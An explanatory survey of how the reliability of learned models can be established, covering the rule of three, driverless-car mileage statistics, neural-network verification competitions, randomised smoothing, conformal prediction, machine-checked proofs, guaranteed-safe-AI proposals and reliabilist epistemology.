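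Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote argued in 2021 that trials of learned models also have difficulties that drug trials largely avoid. A patient can take a pill without knowing whether it is a placebo, but a doctor who sees a model's advice knows they are receiving it. Doctors' trust in the model may also change as they gain experience with it, so its effect in the first month may differ from its effect in the third year.

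The hardest difference to deal with is that developers update models, while a drug remains the same molecule after its trial. An updated model is a different function from inputs to outputs, and an equal score on the old test set doesn't show that it is equivalent. D'Amour and colleagues' networks had equal scores and still diverged on unfamiliar data. New trials are also too slow to cover each update. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022 and the results on interval cancers appeared three years later, whereas developers often replace a general-purpose language model within months.

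In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers of medical software that learns could make certain changes without a full new review, if they had described in advance the kinds of change they planned and how they would test each one. This would work best for small updates that don't change how doctors use the model. An update that changes what doctors see, or how often they accept the model's advice, could make the original trial's results obsolete even if the model did better on every accuracy test.

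## Can testing rule out rare but serious failures?

The MASAI trial could measure how AI support changed breast screening because doctors found cancer in five or six of every 1,000 women. Some failures, such as a car killing someone, must be so much rarer that a test of ordinary size would probably contain none. A short calculation gives the strongest claim about the failure rate that a test with no failures can support.

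### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of its other uses. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence, the tester rejects every value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

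If the spam filter had made no mistakes on its 2,000 test messages, the provider could put its error rate below 0.15 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser bound of 2.7 per cent because it doesn't take into account that there were no mistakes. Even with the tighter bound, supporting a failure rate below one in a million requires 3 million uses without a failure. Supporting a rate below one in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the first requirement from 3 million uses to about 4.7 million.

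The rule assumes that the test cases resemble actual use and that someone notices every failure. If the checker misses half of the failures, a clean record supports only an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate.

### Software that must almost never fail

Safety engineers faced this problem long before they used learned models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached it with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

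t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An observer who already had good reason to trust the program could be more confident. But if the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test lasts only 1,000, nearly all the confidence that it meets this requirement must come from beliefs held before the test.

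Aviation usually limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million hours of flying. Even if the fleet flew all of those hours without a failure, its record would support only a limit 30 times weaker than the requirement.

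Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the test much, because the most frequent faults usually appear first. In data from one military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time between failures rose by a factor of 3.7 while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. To be as confident as before, the tester has to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

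Another idea is to have three teams each write a version of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when two versions fail together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how much this depends on assuming that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two versions instead fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system fails over 300 times as often, but a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard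 for every programmer.

Other evidence has limits too. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a development method that has succeeded ten times out of ten, with nothing else known about it, still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing next time. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all these sources raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a weaker requirement or give up demonstrating the stronger one by experiment and instead choose their methods by extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning.

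Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the larger system so that it doesn't need nearly perfect software, for example by adding simple, separate safety mechanisms. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stand by their argument but say they never set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, so it matters more whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct. Littlewood and Strigini also put more weight on the probability that a program contains no faults at all, since proofs and careful design are evidence for that rather than for any particular failure rate. A very small program might plausibly meet this standard. A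 learned model that makes mistakes in ordinary tests has faults, though it might still satisfy some narrower property without exception.

### The driverless-car calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in the US. The table gives the miles needed at 95 per cent confidence.

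| Aim of the test | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to that of human drivers to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rate 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

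The first row applies the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate the cars' safety through test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended adding simulations, tests of chosen scenarios, mathematical modelling and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Even then, they expected some uncertainty to remain.

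### What 271 million miles show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to its own analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

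The comparison could still be biased. Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human figure on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The human figure also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it is the right comparison for judging the effect on current road safety, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

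The evidence about deaths is much weaker. The analysis combines fatal and serious-injury crashes in one category, and reports 95 per cent fewer crashes of this kind, or about three instead of 58. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and would have had about a 5 per cent chance of causing none. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million required, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also only a rough guide, because it includes motorcycles, freeways and country roads.

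The fall in serious crashes gives some reason to expect fewer deaths. If the same share of serious crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers, deaths should also have fallen by about 95 per cent. This is plausible for familiar kinds of crash, such as collisions at junctions, where the cars had 96 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. But software can fail in ways that people don't, and those failures might kill someone before they had caused many minor injuries.

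The record also covers a limited range of driving. It compares crashes on surface streets, not freeways, in five areas with little or no snow. Analysts caution that the cars use only city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Results can differ even between such cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles driven up to 2024. The cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes that must be reported to the police, but in Austin their rate was higher than human drivers'. The company's figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, though they cover different crashes and a different period.

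Changes to the software weaken the inference further. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as saying that Kalra and Paddock's calculation is right but that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. If a new release drives 20 million miles without a death, that record alone supports only an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The same mileage would be plenty to check the rate of injury crashes, since human drivers would have about 75 over that distance. The company can count earlier releases' miles as evidence about deaths only if it has a separate argument that the update introduced no dangerous new fault.

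Waymo relies on a safety case rather than the road record to approve a release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The road record then helps show whether this approval process has worked.

### Can one error defeat a claim of reliability?

These calculations count serious failures, but the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that even if an algorithm is almost always right, a single sufficiently serious error can cast doubt on whether it has real knowledge of its subject. Humphreys calls such errors statistically insignificant but serious. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of a face-recognition program that has an excellent record but places an innocent person at a crime scene.

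The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, another of Durán's examples, helps explain why one error might matter so much. Engineers had reused navigation software that worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently, and the software tried to store a speed too large for the space allotted to it. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. The failure followed many successes, but it exposed a fault that would have recurred on similar flights. But a harmless error could have exposed the same fault. An error's cause determines what it indicates about other cases, while its seriousness affects how much reliability people should demand.

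Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem and responds with a defense of computational reliabilism. On this view, indicators such as technical tests, sound scientific practice and expert scrutiny justify trust in an algorithm's outputs. Durán sets conditions for keeping, suspending or revising that trust after a serious error.

Some errors are random, such as a brief calculation fault, and Durán regards these as bad luck that need not end trust in the algorithm. The user can identify them by running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test requires no knowledge of how the algorithm works, but it shows little if the error does not recur. A language model that gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of runs will pass two reruns 98 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 clean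 reruns to put the rate below 1 per cent. Some events, such as a rocket launch, cannot be rerun at all. Durán would treat the Ariane case as one in which engineers relied on the wrong indicator.

For Durán, an indicator supports trust after circumstances change only if the methods behind it also work in the new setting. A face-recognition program may be reliable until people start wearing surgical masks. Its users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone adapts the program. A user who knows that the program measures the mouth and nose can predict this problem. A user who doesn't know this could still discover the problem by testing masked faces, but would first have to think of masks as a possible problem.

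An indicator can also be wrong from the start. In 2016 two researchers reported that a neural network could separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán's anti-defeat condition requires users to abandon an indicator when a better one is available and would undermine their belief in the output. Here, established theories of crime are grounds for rejecting facial features as evidence, however accurate the network is. Users need to know about crime to apply the condition in this case, but they don't need to know how the network works. For Ariane 5, however, the better indicator would have been a check that the software could handle the new rocket's speeds, and that check requires knowledge of the code.

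Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant indicator. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. For such cases, Durán would let the relevant community of experts override other indicators after debate and checking. A doctor could have caught this error by reading the patient's history, without knowing how NarxCare calculated its score. But to protect other pet owners from it, someone had to find out which prescriptions the system counted. Durán admits that this makes people partly responsible for justification again, and recommends such checks only for critical outputs, since checking everything would defeat the purpose of using the algorithm.

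These conditions therefore don't require anyone to follow every step of a calculation, but several of them work much better if users know what the algorithm measures and what data it uses. They mostly guide people after an error has been found, and can't show beforehand that an algorithm with a clean record has no serious fault.

Durán doubts that they cover every case, but argues that Humphreys may be asking for more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. An AI system from BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The drug proved effective, but it can make people more vulnerable to other viruses, which is especially dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. Durán sees no reason to stop trusting the AI's results for other patients. That seems right, but the AI's success rate doesn't identify the patients at risk, whereas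 doctors can identify them because they know how the drug affects the immune system.

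## What can be proved about a trained model or a single output?

A proof can cover every possible input at once, whereas nobody can test a program for 3 billion hours. The proof starts from the finished network's weights, so it needs no i.i.d. assumption and, unlike a generalisation bound, no training data. But someone has to state exactly what the network must do and for which inputs.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

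A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and pass the sum through an activation function. One widely used activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x and two ReLU units, and its output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An engineer wants to prove that the output stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Bounding each unit separately is quick, but it only shows that the output is at most 2, since each unit can be as large as 1. Considering positive and negative inputs separately gives a tighter bound. If x is positive or zero, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases prove that the output stays below 1.5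 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

A network with n ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wanted to verify networks with 300 ReLUs, which could mean about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their program therefore splits only when it has to:

1. It writes the region of inputs, the network's weights and the opposite of the desired property as linear equations and inequalities. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its value before the function and one for its value after.
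2. It searches for values that satisfy all of these, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. At first it lets the two variables of a ReLU disagree.
3. It corrects the disagreements one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the corrections don't settle it.

The program either finds an input that breaks the property or shows that none exists. Earlier tools of this kind could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

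The 45 networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and chooses one of five pieces of advice, such as to turn or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

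These networks are now easy to verify. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 standard questions about them, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The tools proved the property for 139 questions and found a counterexample for the other 47. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines quickly computed bounds on each unit with splitting into cases.

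| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty depends on more than the network's size. Some of the questions about VGGNet16 allowed a change to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLUs, and the ones in the competition were tiny by current standards.

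### Gaps between the proof and the aircraft

Verification tools can be wrong. If two tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that shows it, so a false "proved" goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose faulty tools. The organisers penalised ACT for ten results on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need an independent check. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. The runner-up, vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

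Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. An input close to the boundary of a property can therefore violate it on one machine and not on another.

A proof about ACAS Xu covers only a function of five numbers. It doesn't establish that the sensors measured those numbers correctly or that the aircraft can turn in time. For images, the property to be proved is usually that the answer stays the same if each pixel changes slightly. One benchmark is closer to ordinary use and covers the movement of a camera while a robot looks at a room. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

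Proofs about images also cover only small changes to one picture at a time. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove that no small change alters the label. One of the best networks for CIFAR-10 has an ordinary accuracy of 83.5 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. For a similar network trained to resist changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so applying it to new pictures requires the same assumptions as applying any other test score.

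### Why verification can be slow

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but a method that found one quickly for every network would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Edoardo Manino's benchmark in the 2026 competition illustrates the connection by turning 3-SAT problems into networks. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing values for v yes–no variables so that they satisfy c conditions, each an "or" statement with three parts. Each of Manino's networks has c + 2v hidden units and can produce a certain output only if some choice of values satisfies every condition. Anyone who could quickly verify all such networks could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT. Four tools solved all 100 networks in the benchmark, which had up to 100 variables. This is consistent with NP-completeness,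 which concerns the worst case, because many actual cases are much easier.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger claim, that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Because the networks grow only in proportion to the 3-SAT problem, the hypothesis implied that verification also takes exponential time in the worst case. That argument no longer works, because an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

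The NP-completeness result still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis. Whether any NP-complete problem has a fast general solution remains open. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't automatically speed up verification. Using it would require encoding all of a network's arithmetic in yes–no variables, which takes far more variables than the network has ReLUs. An algorithm that is slightly better than exponential in the number of those variables can still be slower than splitting the ReLUs into cases.

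### Certifying an answer by adding noise

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size, because it treats the network as a black box. In exchange, its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with a probability p above one half, no change to the image smaller than

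R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof is based on the worst case. Among all networks that give the answer with probability p, the one that an altered image could harm most gives the answer on exactly one side of a flat boundary. Moving the image a distance r towards the other side lowers this network's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). For every other network, the probability after a move of the same distance is at least as high.

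Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies. The reasoning behind the rule of three, applied at 99.9 per cent confidence instead of 95, gives a lower bound of 0.9931 for p. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is 2.46, so the certified radius is 1.23. With 100,000 copies that all agree, it would be about 1.9. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is more than the certificate based on 1,000 copies covers.

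On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

The certificate guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's prediction is stable. It does not cover the original network or show that the prediction is correct. For example, a network that labeled every picture a cat would get a strong certificate for each one.

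### Sets that usually contain the right answer

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, does give a guarantee about correct answers. Suppose a hospital has a model that assigns a probability to each of 20 possible diagnoses, and 999 past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training. To be right 90 per cent of the time, the hospital replaces the single diagnosis with a set:

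1. For each past case, compute a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Sort the 999 scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, report every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The proof assumes only that the 999 past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. This is always true of i.i.d. cases. If no two scores are equal, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis, which is still unknown, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among the 1,000 scores. If that score is below the threshold, at most 899 past scores are smaller, so its rank is 900 or lower. If it is above the threshold, at least 900 past scores are smaller, so its rank is 901 or higher. The set therefore contains the true diagnosis with a probability of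 exactly 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. Ties can only raise this probability.

The model can be of any kind, even a bad one. A model that is poor at diagnosis will still reach 90 per cent, but its sets will contain most of the 20 diagnoses.

The 90 per cent is an average over both new patients and the different collections of past cases the hospital might have gathered. For one collection of 999 cases, the long-run share of sets that contain the right diagnosis will usually be between 88 and 92 per cent. The 90 per cent is also an average over kinds of patient. Suppose nine tenths of the patients are adults and the rest are children. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95 per cent of adults but only 45 per cent of children, the overall figure is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent, so the guarantee still holds.

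The hospital can fix this particular problem by setting a separate threshold for children, using only past cases of children. But children also differ in age, medical history and symptoms, and narrower groups contain fewer past cases. With fewer than nine cases, a set guaranteed to be right 90 per cent of the time has to include every diagnosis.

A guarantee for each individual patient is impossible in general. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved this for predictions of a number, such as blood pressure, when the exact same input never occurs twice. Any method that guarantees 90 per cent coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must give intervals that are infinitely long on average at almost every input. No past patient has exactly the same input as the new one, so without further assumptions the past data give no basis for ruling out any value. If the new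 patients come from a different distribution than the past ones, the cases are no longer exchangeable and even the average guarantee fails.

Language models pose a different difficulty because nobody can list every possible answer. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed splitting an answer into separate claims and deleting those in which the model has little confidence. They calibrate the cut-off so that there is a 90 per cent probability that all the remaining claims are correct. This method suits lists of facts better than arguments, where deleting one step can leave later ones without support. In 2025 Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore kept a step only if they also kept the steps it depends on. On mathematics problems, they reached that 90 per cent level while keeping at least 80 per cent of the claims.

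Such a guarantee covers errors but not omissions, because an answer with every claim deleted contains nothing false. Any mistakes that people or models made in judging the calibration claims also carry over into the guarantee. In the 2026 verification competition, two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, offered a related method that gives only probabilistic guarantees but scales better to large networks.

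### Checking a proof by machine

Sometimes a user can check a model's answer without assessing the model itself. This is easiest in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program can check every step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how often that author is wrong.

A reader can rely on a machine-checked theorem without knowing how reliable the model that wrote it is. For other results, the reader needs either an expert's judgement or an estimate of how often the model makes mistakes. The results that OpenAI released in October 2026 include both kinds. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 188 papers in 103 groups, all written by an internal OpenAI model. Some groups, including the one with a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem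 about the limits of approximation, come with a Lean version. Others don't, and OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The catalogue labels whole groups rather than individual theorems, so a reader has to look up which theorems in a group Lean has checked.

Mathematicians can also gain confidence in a result by finding a simpler proof. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* describes how they did this for one result in the release, that Landau–Siegel zeros (certain exceptional solutions of equations in number theory) do not exist. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained a much simpler proof in conversation with an OpenAI model, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, produced one three pages long. These proofs also owe a lot to AI, but a three-page proof is short enough for an expert to read and check.

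Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people had in mind. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives 0. The formula (n − 1) + 1 = n looks true for every natural number, but in Lean it is false for n = 0, because 0 − 1 is 0 and adding 1 gives 1. A long theorem can depend on dozens of definitions, and a small mistake in one of them can make the theorem much easier to prove or change its meaning. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

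### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to other tasks through interactive proofs, in which a simple verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In a classic illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that a friend says differ in colour. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

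A sound verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability s, whatever the question or prover. A trained model will sometimes fail to find a proof, so Amit and colleagues define its verifiability as an average, the share of questions for which it gives an answer and convinces the verifier. This average measures how often the model is useful, and the bound s still holds for each question.

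In the experiment, the model computed the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose it outputs 53 for 212 and 159, with 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide this combination, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, and s is zero for this task.

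Amit and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. When trained only to give answers, it was right 99.8 per cent of the time but proved nothing. When trained on answers with proofs, it was right 98.8 per cent of the time and proved 60.3 per cent of its answers. Further training that rewarded proofs the verifier accepted raised the share of answers proved to 78.3 per cent. Adding the intermediate steps of the standard calculation to the training examples worked best, with 98.6 per cent of answers right and 96.0 per cent proved. A user who accepted only proved answers from that model would reject some correct ones, about 2.6 per cent of all answers, but would never accept a wrong one.

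Each task needed its own model and a hand-designed verifier. Such verifiers exist for a very wide range of mathematical problems, but all of these problems have an exact definition of a correct answer. There is no such definition for a fair summary or a correct diagnosis. People could do the checking instead, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check perfectly, which people do not.

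### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network's output doesn't establish what will happen when someone acts on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending the proof to those consequences. Their programme has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with a standard set of tests at level 2. They want at least level 8, where a verifier that has run for a limited time can quantify how much it has left uncovered.

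For a self-driving car, the specification would be a ranked list of driving rules, and the world model would describe the car, the road, the weather and how other people behave. Monitors in the car would check whether the world model's assumptions still held and switch to a simpler backup system if they didn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct, but it weakens quickly as n grows. With an ε of one in 1,000 and 1,000 steps, it is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, establishing that through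 testing alone would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could pose the most worrying dangers only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that accurate world models are possible. But a system can carry out its plan with a model of the few things that matter to the plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a model that people can inspect, and the system's own model might be impossible to read.

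Human behaviour is particularly hard to predict, so they suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting a single one. The proof then holds for every behaviour in the range. But if the range is too wide, it may be impossible to prove anything useful. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did could hardly drive down a busy street.

Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least explicit, so engineers can criticise them before the system is in use. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true, and calling the result "guaranteed" could lead people to forget them.

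The specification may be harder to get right than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it.

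They therefore recommend starting with narrower goals, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser's manufacturer can write the specification as a list of forbidden sequences. A proof would then cover every sequence on the list, but not a dangerous one that nobody had thought to add.

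## Is a record of reliability enough to justify believing a model's output?

When Lean has checked a proof, people have a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof. Most model outputs come without such a reason. When a filter labels a message as spam, the user sees only the label and usually doesn't know how the filter works or how it performed in tests. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief based on that label can be justified. Their disagreement began before machine learning, with ordinary sources of belief such as eyesight and memory.

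### Beliefs and their causes

Internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to what justifies it. Feldman and Conee cite such a definition, by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, in *Internalism Defended*. On this view, a justified believer who is asked "How do you know?" should be able to find an answer by reflection.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, dropped the requirement that people with justified beliefs know that they are justified or can say why. On Goldman's account, whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one example, Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. The belief could not have been false, since mathematical truths hold in all circumstances, but it is unjustified because of how Nelson arrived at it.

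According to Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, a belief's justification depends on how often the process that produced it leads to true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly do, while wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the required share of true beliefs is vague but must be well above half. A belief reached by inference also needs justified premises, because even good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions.

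Goldman's theory was about processes in the believer's mind, and a spam filter runs outside that mind. But the philosopher Sanford Goldberg has argued that when people learn something from a speaker, their justification depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed the belief. Applying reliabilism to a filter similarly makes a person's justification depend on a process outside their own mind.

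Two email providers own identical spam filters, but only one has tested its copy. An employee at each provider believes that a message is spam because the filter flagged it. If the filter's reliability alone justifies the belief, both employees are equally justified. An internalist would say that only an employee who knows the test result is justified.

### The clairvoyant and the unexplained app

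In 1980 BonJour described Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence about whether he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to count it as justified, yet Norman has no reason to hold it. Wallis's *Internalism and Irrationality* quotes BonJour's complaint that an externalist must accept beliefs that are "ever so irrational and irresponsible" from the believer's own point of view.

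In a 1990 example, Keith Lehrer replaces the supernatural power with a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. Truetemp thinks it is 104 degrees, has no idea why he thinks so, and has never checked such thoughts against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though his belief is correct and reliably caused.

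Grindrod (2019), in *Computational beliefs*, imagines a similar case in which an app turns up on Bertrand's phone and reports whether people who read his articles enjoyed them. The app gives no information about how it works or how accurate it is, and no well-known company seems to have made it. Grindrod thinks Bertrand has no justification for believing its reports. If the app ran a learned model that was almost always right, Bertrand, like Norman, would have a reliable source but no reason to think it reliable.

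Unlike Norman, whose belief simply appears, Bertrand reads a claim and accepts it. A reliabilist can therefore say that Bertrand's process is believing unfamiliar apps, which would often lead to false beliefs, so his belief is unjustified even though this app is accurate. But if the process is believing this particular app, his belief is justified, so reliabilists need a principled way to choose between such descriptions.

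### How reliabilists reply

Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable. Norman's power resembles processes they consider unreliable, such as telepathy, so they judge his belief unjustified even when told that the power works. This explains the judgement but doesn't show whether it is correct. On this account, people's judgements about learned models will also follow a model's reputation, which can be years out of date.

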